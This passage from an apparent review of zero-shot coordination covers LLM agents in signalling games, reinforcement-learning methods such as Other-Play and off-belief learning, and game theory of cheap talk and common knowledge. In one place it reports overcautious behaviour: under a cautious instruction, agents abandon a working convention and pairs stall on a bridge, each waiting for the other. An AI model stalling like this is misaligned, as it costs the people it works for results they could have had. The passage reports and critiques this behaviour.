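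A harder version of the game gave code agents less opportunity to make this mistake. Alice pressed one of two buttons, and a hidden rule determined which shape Bob saw, so no signaling convention chosen in advance could work for both players. Gemini 3 Pro's program had Bob bail out in the first round, see which lever had been correct, and use that to interpret the shape in later rounds. The average score across models was 51.21, about twice the average in the easier game, though these averages are uncertain, with standard errors of 6 and 14. The result makes sense because an agent that cannot rely on a convention has a strong reason to plan how to learn one.

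### A shared instruction

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents the same short instruction, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It should check whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two players in identical positions could swap the roles it has assigned them.

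The table compares average scores with and without this instruction. The text agent is Grok 4.1 Fast paired with a copy of itself, and the code agents are paired across models.

| Game | Text agent, without | Text agent, with | Code agents, without | Code agents, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round convention game | 95.80 | 50.00 | 25.49 | 36.23 |
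| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 | 7.78 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 | −15.86 | −146.85 | −93.43 |

With the instruction, pairs of text agents scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog, including pairs from different models. Only Alice needs the instruction in this game, because she can protect the pair by removing the wall. A developer could therefore benefit from using it without waiting for competitors to do the same.

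In the ten-round game, text agents given the instruction revealed the lever in every round and earned 50 points, far less than they had earned without it by forming a convention as they played. The instruction led them to treat a code that had just worked as though it were still arbitrary. Hayler and colleagues prefer this excess of caution to a catastrophic clash. That is reasonable when failures do serious harm, but it is a poor choice in a long interaction where an early mistake does little. Code agents averaged less than 50 points even with the instruction. They adjusted their programs in response to it but often failed to handle unusual cases.

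The instruction had mixed results in Brittle Bridge, a game in which two agents must cross a bridge. If both are on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points. The instruction greatly improved Grok 4.1 Fast's average score, so it seems to have prevented most or all collapses. But the share of games that Hayler and colleagues classed as failures rose from 14% to 30%, because more pairs got stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. The instruction warns agents against assigning roles arbitrarily, but in this game an agent has to do so to settle who goes first.

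Examples of good coordination helped less than the instruction did. The researchers added successful games from three other settings to the prompt and tested all 16 pairings of four models, with five games for each pairing. The average in Cat and Dog rose from 3.3 to 4.3, compared with 5 with the instruction. Pairs of different models averaged 4.8 with the examples, so most of the shortfall came from models paired with themselves. With so few games, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

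They also had a language model generate and revise instructions, keeping those that raised scores in two of the games. The resulting instruction was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one and told agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by the partner. It outperformed the hand-written instruction overall when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent. It also brought modest gains when code agents from different models played together, but not when separate programs by the same model did.

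Neither instruction raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, although many of the failures looked familiar. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at two cards of rank 1, but only the newer one was useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that nobody would hint at a useless card, so it played the older one and lost the team's only life.

The study is a preprint, and this small Hanabi is its most complex game. Hayler and colleagues argue that success in such simple games is necessary for reliable coordination in the real world, which may be too strong, since real settings often provide messages or customs that these games leave out. Their table of failure rates also seems to contain an error. It lists failures in 83% of Cat and Dog games between separate Claude programs given the instruction, but their score table shows that those programs always earned 5. The average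 scores are a better guide to the instruction's effect on same-model pairs.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when nobody asks them to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples from experiments with Claude models. In one, 30 agents started work on a shared software project at the same time, and each had to name its own branch (a separate line of work on the code). Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop".

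Even if the other 12 all chose different names, two agents drawn at random would match 35% of the time, which is remarkable when almost any name is possible. These agents needed different names, so two of them would conflict that often. The same rate would be a good result in a game that rewarded matching and gave agents no chance to talk.

Agents that behave alike can also overload a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They responded alike, with programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent wanted its own jobs done, so this case borders on conflict, but they would all have lost less by taking turns. Anthropic presents these as examples from its own tests and does not say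 how often such failures occur. It expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more in their behaviour.

GPT-5.2 miscoordinated in Cat and Dog even when it played with a copy of itself. Copies tend to give the same answer to the same question, but Alice has to decide how to signal a cat, while Bob has to decide what a light means. Being identical does not guarantee that their answers match unless the model bases both on the same stable code.

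Copies can even do worse than strangers. In a game with five identical levers and ten rounds, each player sees the levers under its own random numbering, which stays fixed. One of Claude Opus 4.5's programs starts with its own lever 1. After a mismatch, it moves to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than its current one, and otherwise stays. Since 1 is the lowest number, two copies that start on different levers swap places. Each then sees its partner on a lower number, so both stay for the rest of the game. They match only if they happen to start on the same lever, so they average 2 points out of 10.

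DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that also starts with lever 1 but copies its partner after every failure. If it meets the Claude program and their first levers differ, each switches to the other's lever in the second round. Claude's program then stays on its lever and DeepSeek's copies it, so they match from the third round onwards and average 8.4 points. Claude's programs actually averaged 2.27 points in self-play and 6.20 with other models' programs. Agents that reason to the same depth get stuck for much the same reason.

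Newer models sometimes avoid conflicts by working separately. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together for 12 hours, with a forum where they could talk. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and few were accepted into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but each agent mainly worked on its own files. This approach is reliable, but it gives up much of what cooperation could achieve. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

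### The collaboration gap

Talking does not reliably prevent miscoordination, even between two agents with one simple task. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. They first gave each model the whole maze, then two partial maps that together showed everything. Finally, they gave two copies of the model one partial map each. The copies could write anything to each other for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move.

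The score measures how much of the route the agents completed. If the shortest route has eight steps and they end two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Each model had 100 trials in each setting. Half of the models were nearly perfect when working alone with the whole maze. About a third did significantly worse when the same information was split over two maps. When it was split between two copies of a model, nearly all the models scored reliably lower than they had alone. Difficulty combining the maps cannot explain the whole drop, because each model had already worked with both partial maps by itself.

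One failure between two copies of Grok 3 closely resembles the clash over the light. The first copy gave positions as row and column but did not say so, and the second read them as column and row. The mismatch did not show at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same under either reading, so the copies' early agreement was no evidence that they were using the same system. The mismatch began to matter only when they discussed a position such as (1,2).

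Stronger models tended to do better, with exceptions. Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini, and small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) lost an especially large share of their solo performance when working in pairs. The models' opening messages may partly explain these differences. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve the mazes alone, explained its symbols but did not propose a way to describe positions or clearly state where it was starting. In a larger sample of conversations, pairs that did more to establish such common ground scored higher, after the researchers controlled for model family and route length.

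When different models worked together, results also depended heavily on which one spoke first. To help weaker models, Davidson and colleagues had a stronger model handle the first two to eight turns before a weaker one took over. This closed much of the performance gap, presumably because the weaker model could keep using the terms the stronger one had set out.

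## Training agents for partners they have not met

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning can discourage private codes by changing which habits earn a reward. Ordinary self-play gives full reward for any code that both training partners understand. Several newer methods change training so that using such codes no longer benefits the agent. Others don't discourage the codes but prepare an agent for partners who use them.

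### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, requires a list of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged. In every training game, the program picks a symmetry φ at random and applies it to one partner's policy. The agents therefore learn to maximize

J_OP = average over all φ of J(a₁, φ(a₂))

instead of the self-play score J(a₁, a₂). In practice, the program does not touch the policies. It gives each agent its own relabelled view of the game, so the Hanabi cards that one agent sees as red may look green to the other.

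In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine levers that pay 1, but it always leaves the 0.9 lever in place. If the agents settle on one of the nine, the relabelled partner pulls the same lever one time in nine, for an average payoff of 1/9. If they settle on the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time, so Other-Play selects it. In Cat and Dog, exchanging "on" and "off" turns one code for signalling with the light into the other. If Alice uses the light, the agents then score 10 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of 0, so she does better to remove the wall for a payoff of 5.

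Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two versions of their Hanabi agent. The plain version's cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. The score of the other version, which also predicts which cards are playable, rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. In the test with board game players, teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on 2.

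Other-Play requires someone to specify the task's symmetries, which is easy for card colours but may be hard in a less structured task. It also removes only conventions that depend on an arbitrary label. One trained agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play cannot penalize this rule because swapping the colours does not change it, even though a new partner would not guess it. The simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with each other, but larger ones developed different strategies and scored lower in cross-play.

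### Ties between equally good policies

Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is the best rule designers can agree on if their agents share no labels. Without labels, a designer is as likely to end up with any relabelled version of a policy as with the original, and J_OP is the average score under those conditions. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that this argument assumes only one policy reaches the highest J_OP, and they give a small game in which two incompatible policies both reach it.

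Two agents each choose between two levers, twice. They gain 1 point each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only pick at random, for an average of 0. If they don't match, they pick at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever, and either plan earns a certain point. Both plans average 0.5 points over the two rounds, and relabelling the levers changes neither plan. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5.

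Goyal and Janssen raised the same difficulty about learning from history. It arises here because a relabelling lasts for the whole game, so the agents can use the first round to identify the levers in the second. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than imperfect training, may explain why plain Other-Play agents in Hanabi scored over 8 points less in cross-play than in self-play.

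Treutlein and colleagues propose that both designers use the same tie-breaking function. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, uses the function to assign each policy a number, and keeps the policy with the highest number. The function must not depend on labels. It could, for example, favour the policy whose actions are most alike from round to round, which would select "repeat". In their experiments, the function used a neural network with random weights to turn records of play into numbers. When each designer chose among up to 32 policies, cross-play scores came close to the best possible in both test games.

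Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, but argue that this result shows a flaw in the problem itself. Two designers who share a random network to break ties have made an arbitrary agreement, much as if they had agreed to pull the left lever. "Repeat what worked" is a more acceptable tie-breaker because people might think of it independently.

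Some games may have no acceptable tie-breaker. In another example from Treutlein and colleagues, one agent has an extra job in the third round, which makes the two agents distinguishable. If the agents fail to match in the first round, Other-Play uses this difference to decide which of them switches levers. But nothing about having an extra job suggests which agent should switch, so Other-Play could equally well choose either. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both agents pick at random. Other-Play never learns to do that, because the random policy scores lower on Other-Play's own objective.

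### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need a list of symmetries. It changes how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. The developer chooses a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The new policy π₁ then treats all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, but expects π₁ to choose all future ones. The value of action a after history h is

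Q(a | h) = sum over hidden situations s of P(s | h, π₀) × V(a, s),

where V(a, s) is the expected payoff from taking a in situation s and following π₁ afterwards. The agent learns to prefer actions with a high Q.

A random Alice turns the light on as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from it. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. Alice expects this, so to her a signal is worth 0.5, bailing out is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5. If she expected Bob to act at random, she would not remove the wall, because he might ignore the animal in front of him. With three equally likely actions for Bob, removing the wall would be worth about −4.8. An older approach, which trains the best response to a random partner, makes this mistake. Off-belief learning avoids it by assuming that only past moves were random.

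Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁, whatever random seed the training starts from. In a game where players take turns, the last player's best action depends only on beliefs derived from π₀, which fixes its policy. The player before can then work out its own best action, and so on back to the first move. Designers can choose different π₀ and still get the same π₁ if each π₀ ignores private information, because all such policies lead to the same beliefs.

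In Hanabi, such an agent infers from a hint of "green" only that the card is green. It scores 20.92 out of 25 with a copy of itself, so players can earn most of the points without inferring anything from each other's choices. To allow some inference, the developer repeats the process with π₁ in place of π₀. A level-2 agent then assumes that past actions came from a sensible level-1 player. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, it concludes that the partner probably knows something bad about that move. Agents at higher levels gain some of the benefit of private codes, but every developer who repeats the process the same number of times should arrive at the same inferences.

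A drawback is that the agent also ignores conventions that form during play. Suppose that Cat and Dog lasts ten rounds and both players see the animal at the end of each. Alice could turn on the light for a cat in the first round, Bob could bail out, and from then on both could take "on" to mean cat. They would earn about 90 points. But a level-1 Bob treats Alice's first signal as random even after he has seen the cat, so he learns nothing from it about her next one. Alice therefore removes the wall every time, and the pair earns 50 points. Higher levels do not help, because a level-2 Bob assumes the light comes from a level-1 Alice, who has no reason to connect it with the animal. The written instruction for language models had the same effect in their ten-round game.

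Treutlein and colleagues note that the best policies for unfamiliar partners often create conventions during play. Agents trained with Other-Play can learn to do this, but the method does not determine whether a pair should keep its first code or reverse it. Off-belief learning avoids this ambiguity by doing without a code.

### High-entropy training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that developers can often get the same benefit from a standard algorithm by changing one setting. They used independent PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which each agent updates its own policy. To keep agents exploring, PPO usually includes a small reward for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all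 actions are equally likely. A number α sets the size of the entropy reward.

The effect of α is easy to calculate in the cut-down version of Cat and Dog, in which Alice can only use the light. There, x and y measured how strongly Alice and Bob lean towards one code, and the pair's average payoff was 10xy. According to the condition that Forkel and colleagues derive, training comes to rest when

x = tanh(10y/α) and y = tanh(10x/α).

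The tanh of any nonzero number is closer to zero than the number itself. If α is 10 or more, each lean would therefore have to be weaker than the other, which is impossible unless both are zero, so no code can survive. If α is below 10, training can also end in either of the two codes. At α = 5, for instance, both leans settle at about 0.96 or both at about −0.96, depending on how the pair started.

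Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of the general kind they study has such a threshold, above which training has only one possible end point. Relabelling the game always turns an end point into an end point, so if there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged. It therefore cannot contain a code that favours one arbitrary label over another.

At this end point the agents may still act very randomly and score badly. After training, the developer therefore makes each agent always take its most probable action. In a version of Cat and Dog where removing the wall lowers the score by 3, agents trained with α of at least 8.1 then remove the wall, name the animal and score 7.

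The table shows how this method compares with the others in two-player Hanabi.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder, ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| The same with Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, original, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Off-belief learning, later version, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.30 |
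| PPO, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| PPO, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The first three rows come from a harder test, in which the agents also had different network designs. The last two rows are directly comparable and show a gain of 9 points in cross-play and a loss of 0.03 in self-play. The previous record in cross-play was 24.30. The improvement over off-belief learning is tiny, but the method is much simpler, and each training run took just over 40 hours, compared with over 240.

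The gain was even larger with more players. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28 in three-player Hanabi and from 0.31 to 24.10 in four-player Hanabi. With five players, an α of 0.08 increased the score from 0.32 to 21.27. Each average comes from only four or five training runs. Still, such large differences suggest that some early failures of self-play may be largely due to settings that developers chose based only on self-play scores.

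The theorem covers an idealized form of training, with a separate entry for every situation and exact updates. In an earlier version of the paper, Forkel and colleagues also claimed a guarantee for ordinary training steps, which rely on noisy estimates. They later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although they still believe it is true.

High entropy can also prevent agents from learning useful behaviour. When Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for removing the wall to 8, the agents learned to bail out for a score of 1, even though removing the wall still led to a score of 2 if Bob named the right animal. The entropy reward kept Bob's choices partly random during training, so Alice could not rely on him to name even an animal he could see. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents learned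 almost nothing. A small gap by itself therefore does not show that training succeeded, since two agents that both play badly can have one.

### One agreement in place of many

Other-Play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training all work best if the partner's developer uses the same method. One objection is that a shared method is itself a prior agreement, so the agents are not really strangers. If developers are allowed to agree on a method, they could also agree to run the same program with the same random seed. Their agents would be identical and would pass any cross-play test, but the developers would have learned nothing about how to deal with unfamiliar partners.

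One general agreement can replace many specific ones. Hu and colleagues give the example of cars from several manufacturers that meet new traffic situations every day. The manufacturers cannot list every situation beforehand. An agreement about narrow bridges does not help at a blocked lane, but a general rule such as Other-Play applies to both. Hayler and colleagues based their written instruction for language models on this kind of rule.

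This reply is incomplete, since developers still need to know how much they have to agree on.

 

Treutlein and colleagues propose that separate training runs may share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code, though they acknowledge that the boundary is vague. The boundary matters in high-entropy training. The entropy coefficient α looks like a parameter, which runs may not share, but its value determines whether two PPO agents from different runs can play Hanabi together.

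The evidence so far suggests that a fairly loose agreement between developers can be enough. Forkel and colleagues paired two-player Hanabi agents trained with different values of α and found them almost perfectly compatible when both values were high and close together. Developers could therefore agree on "high entropy" without fixing an exact number. They might still have to discuss memory, because networks that saw only the latest observation needed a much higher α. The Yokai experiment also suggests that loose agreement can work. In it, Wolski and colleagues varied details of an Other-Play program such as the learning-rate schedule, the number of layers and the starting weights. They kept only the versions with good self-play scores, but a real developer could apply the same filter without meeting any partner.

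Designers also have to agree on a method, which is itself a coordination problem. It is easier than the one their agents face, because designers can talk, publish and take years to agree.

### Varied training partners

A developer who does not expect such an agreement can instead train an agent with many kinds of partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, runs self-play several times separately and saves copies of the agents at different stages of training. It then trains a new agent to maximize its average score with all of these copies. Copies from different runs have different habits, and copies from early in training are less skilled, so the new agent practices with partners that vary in both habits and skill.

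What an agent learns depends on which partners are in the collection. In the lever game, an agent that trains only with self-play partners will never learn to pull the odd lever. In Cat and Dog, a collection split evenly between the two codes would make the light worth 0 on average and could teach Alice to remove the wall. She could learn this only from partners who know what to do once the wall is removed, and a Bob trained in self-play may never have seen that happen. While developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried training with a population of agents in Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

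Jha and colleagues introduced another approach, Cross-Environment Cooperation, in 2025. Their agent trains only with itself, but in many automatically generated environments. A habit that works in one environment may fail in the next, so training favors general rules, such as keeping out of a partner's way. The developer must be able to generate new environments, which is simple for a video game and harder for a real workplace.

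Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar variety from a single environment. Their program picks a state of the game, such as a cook standing on a certain tile, and fines the training partner for entering it:

new reward = original reward − α if the partners enter the blocked state,

where α is now the size of the fine. (In practice, the fine grows gradually as they approach that state.) The partner has to find another way to do the job, perhaps by walking around the kitchen in the opposite direction. Blocking different states produces partners with different habits, all of them reasonably competent. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, under the original reward, and never learns which state is off limits to its partner.

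Some states are essential, such as a cook picking up a plate. Blocking them would produce a useless partner, so the program estimates how much blocking each state lowers the score and gradually stops blocking those that lower it most. In Counter Circuit, the full method scored 168 in cross-play. It scored 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states and 69 without the copies of itself.

Kang and colleagues compared several methods in the Overcooked kitchens and in a game called Multi-Destination Spread. In that game, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each go to a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents almost always reach the top score of 990 with their own training partners. The table gives average cross-play scores with partners trained by the same method.

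| Task | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Destination Spread | 77 | 236 | not tested | 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State blocking did best in every row. In Counter Circuit, its self-play and cross-play scores still differed by 78 points, compared with 4 for Fictitious Co-Play, but state blocking is the better method there because it scored higher in both.

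The comparison has some weaknesses. Kang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and tuned their own method separately for each task. They also did not compare state blocking with the wider range of starting positions that Gessler and colleagues used. That simpler remedy reached 193 in Forced Coordination, against 160 for state blocking, although the two studies trained their agents differently.

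These tasks also suit training with varied partners. Every agent can see the whole grid or kitchen, so an agent that has trained with partners who behave in many different ways can watch where its current partners are heading and take what they leave free. In Hanabi, by contrast, a player may have to act on an unfamiliar hint before seeing any other evidence of what it means. State blocking might still help in Hanabi, but the published tests don't show that it does.

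In tests with people, which were more extensive than most, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with an agent trained by each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. They did not know which method had trained their partner. The state-blocking agents had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the participants' varying experience with the game.

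### Partners trained by another method

Agents from separate training runs of the same method may coordinate well because they can handle unfamiliar partners, or because the method always produces nearly the same agent. Testing them together, known as cross-play, cannot distinguish these explanations. Off-belief learning is designed to give every developer the same policy, so a high cross-play score mainly confirms that the training worked.

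Cat and Dog shows that such a score may be a poor guide to results with other partners. Two off-belief agents earn 5. An off-belief Alice also earns 5 with a self-play Bob, as long as he names the animal he sees. But if a self-play Alice uses the light, an off-belief Bob bails out and the pair gets only 0.5. That is better than the 10 points they would lose if he were certain to misread her signal, but Bob could have earned 10 by learning her code. The method therefore protects the pair fully when Alice uses it but only partly when Bob does.

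Wolski and colleagues do not address this problem because they assume that all developers have agreed on a method. They contrast their work with that of Lucas and Allen, who in 2022 proposed testing agents from different methods together. Some researchers now report results for pairs trained by the same method and for pairs trained by different methods. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), agents trained by Other-Play scored lower with each other than in self-play, yet worked surprisingly well with ordinary self-play agents. The paper also introduced R3D2, an agent trained by self-play, which did about as well with partners from other runs as with its own and worked especially well with off-belief agents. How well a method's agents play with each other is therefore an unreliable guide to how well they play with agents trained by other methods.

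Hu and colleagues tested agents trained by off-belief learning with three outside partners: one that imitated human players and two trained by other forms of reinforcement learning. The agents played well with these partners, and agents at level 2 and above did better than agents at level 1. Kang and colleagues paired agents from six methods with one another. Most did much worse with partners from other methods than with partners trained by their own method, and state-blocking agents had the highest average score. The record Hanabi score for high-entropy training was measured only among agents trained by that method.

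People differ even more from an agent's training partners than unfamiliar agents do. Hu and colleagues tested an Other-Play agent with board game players. It was the best of a group that averaged 22.07 in cross-play, but it averaged only 15.75 with the players. Part of that drop must be due to the players' mistakes, since none was an expert.

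## Messages, shared signals and fixed rules in place of experience

Training agents to work with strangers is less necessary if the agents can talk to each other. Before a round of Cat and Dog, Alice could tell Bob "I'll turn the light on for a dog", and the pair would earn 10 points the first time they met. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it does not itself change the payoffs. It also does not bind the speaker, and the listener cannot check it.

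### Why a teammate's word is enough

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Their town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Eating together earns each of them 3 points at a good restaurant and 1 at the station. If they go to different places they get nothing, except that anyone who goes to the station alone loses 2. Without talking, they could each pick a good restaurant at random, for an average of 3 × 1/3 = 1, or treat the station as a focal point and get 1 for certain. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto can join her and they each get 3.

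Roberto can believe her message because it is both self-signalling and self-committing. Self-signalling means that she wants him to believe it if it is true and not if it is false. Self-committing means that once she thinks he believes it, going to Eatery 2 is her best choice.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a message can pass the second test and still deserve no trust. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits still wants her partner to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Her promise to hunt stag is therefore weak evidence that she will, although Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

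Aumann's objection does not apply to a common-interest game. Alice and Bob share one payoff, so Bob's best reply to whatever Alice plans to do is also the best one for her, and she can never gain by making him expect something else. Even a small difference in preferences weakens this guarantee. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talk helped them coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

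### What talk takes for granted

A message only works if the listener gives it the meaning the speaker intended. In theory, a listener could treat everything the speaker says as noise, and the speaker would then have no reason to choose her words carefully. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, notes that adding a round of talk to a game therefore does not make coordination the only possible prediction. Farrell and Rabin argue, however, that people who share a rich language such as English start from a sentence's usual meaning and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

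Agents can also wrongly assume that they share a language. Farrell and Rabin mention the American visitor to Greece, where "ne" means yes and the word for no sounds like "okay". The visitor may misunderstand an answer and act on it confidently, whereas someone who realised they didn't know the language would ask again. The two copies of Grok 3 made a similar mistake when they read the same coordinates in opposite orders.

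The agents also need a way to decide who speaks first. If Susan and Roberto announce different restaurants at the same moment, their messages don't settle where to meet. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. It does little harm if both can go on talking. With two options and random announcements, they agree half the time in each round, so after ten rounds they would still disagree in only about one conversation in 1,000. Talking then works like the repeated games in which two strangers build a convention, except that a failed round only wastes time. But two copies of a program that makes no random choices could both announce "I'll go first" at the narrow tunnel in every round.

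Finally, the agents have to notice that they need to agree on something. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light in opposite ways, each described its own interpretation as natural, so neither would have had an obvious reason to ask the other, even with a channel for messages. A channel also doesn't help when the agents must act before a message can arrive.

### A signal that both agents can see

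Agents that cannot talk may still observe the same event. In 1974 Aumann described how players can use such an event, now called a correlation device, to coordinate their actions. A traffic light is the usual example.

Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same time, and each independently goes or waits with probability 1/2. One goes while the other waits with probability 1/2, both wait with probability 1/4, and both go and crash with probability 1/4. A light that shows green to one car and red to the other raises the probability of the first outcome from 1/2 to 1. Neither driver has a reason to disobey the light, because a driver who sees green expects the other to wait, and a driver who sees red expects the other to go.

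Without a light, the cars could reduce the risk of a crash by advancing less often. If each advances with probability q per turn and they keep trying until at least one moves, the chance of a crash is q/(2 − q). To reduce this to one in a million, q has to be about 0.000002, and the cars would wait about 250,000 turns on average, or nearly three days at one turn per second. With the light, they get through at once, however bad a crash would be.

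A traffic light contains no information about which car ought to go first, and its signal could be random. If two drivers only want to pass safely, a fixed rule such as "the car on the right goes first" would work equally well, but a random signal is also fair. Farrell and Rabin point out that when two players prefer different meeting places, a shared random signal (a "correlation device") can give each player their favourite equally often, while ordinary talk tends to turn into an argument.

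Whether each driver knows that the other can see the light also matters. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this with a puzzle about children who cannot see their own foreheads. Two of them are muddy, so every child can already see at least one muddy forehead. Their father announces to the group that at least one child is muddy, then asks who can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Neither muddy child can answer at first. Each then realises that the other would have answered at once if it had seen only clean foreheads, so both answer when he asks again. If the father had told each child this privately, none of them could have worked it out.

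A public fact of this kind is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses give the meaning of a red light as an example, since every licensed driver has learned it. The light therefore depends on a convention too, but it has the advantage that drivers learn this one convention before they set out and can use it with strangers at every junction.

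### Messages that may not arrive

Common knowledge is hard to create by sending messages. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formalized in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, that one will be defeated. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". If it arrives, B sends an acknowledgement so that A knows it did, but B then does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the generals as a team with identical payoffs, playing against an environment that controls the messenger, so this is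 a pure case of miscoordination.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate an attack if neither general may ever attack alone. Suppose a plan worked after k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must also attack even if it didn't arrive. This means k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but with no messages B has never heard of the attack, so the only safe plan is one in which nobody ever attacks.

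Most real tasks can tolerate a small risk. Let a joint attack be worth 1 and a lone attack cost L. General A sends n copies of the message and attacks regardless, and B attacks if at least one copy arrives. If each copy is lost independently with probability ε, the average payoff is

1 − εⁿ(1 + L).

With ε = 0.1 and L = 1,000, sending one copy of the message gives an expected payoff of about −99, three copies give roughly 0, and five give 0.99. If A waited for an acknowledgement before attacking, the risk would mostly shift to B, which would attack alone whenever the acknowledgement got lost.

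The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but if the network is down, all five will be lost. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the probability of failure is hard to estimate in many of the situations the problem was meant to represent. Uncertain delays cause a milder version of the difficulty. Halpern and Moses show that agents in practical systems cannot guarantee acting at exactly the same moment, but can often guarantee acting within a known interval of each other. This weaker guarantee is enough for a car at a bridge, provided that the other car waits out the interval.

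The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 seems more worrying, because the players refuse to act even when a small risk would be worth taking. On good days, Alice and Bob earn 10 each if both choose B. Anyone who chooses B alone loses 20, and anyone who chooses A loses nothing. On other days, which are more common, both should choose A. Only Alice learns what kind of day it is. If it is good, her computer sends a message to Bob's, and the two computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so an exchange averages 100 messages.

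Suppose Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, with probability 0.01, or the reply was, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Bob received nothing and will choose A. By choosing B, Alice would lose 20 more than half the time and gain at most 10 otherwise, so she chooses A. If Bob has received one message and then nothing, he has the same doubt about his reply. He knows that Alice will choose A if it was lost, so he chooses A too. The same reasoning applies to each further message, and Rubinstein proved that in equilibrium they choose A however many messages get through. He found it hard to believe that a player who had seen, say, 17 messages would do this.

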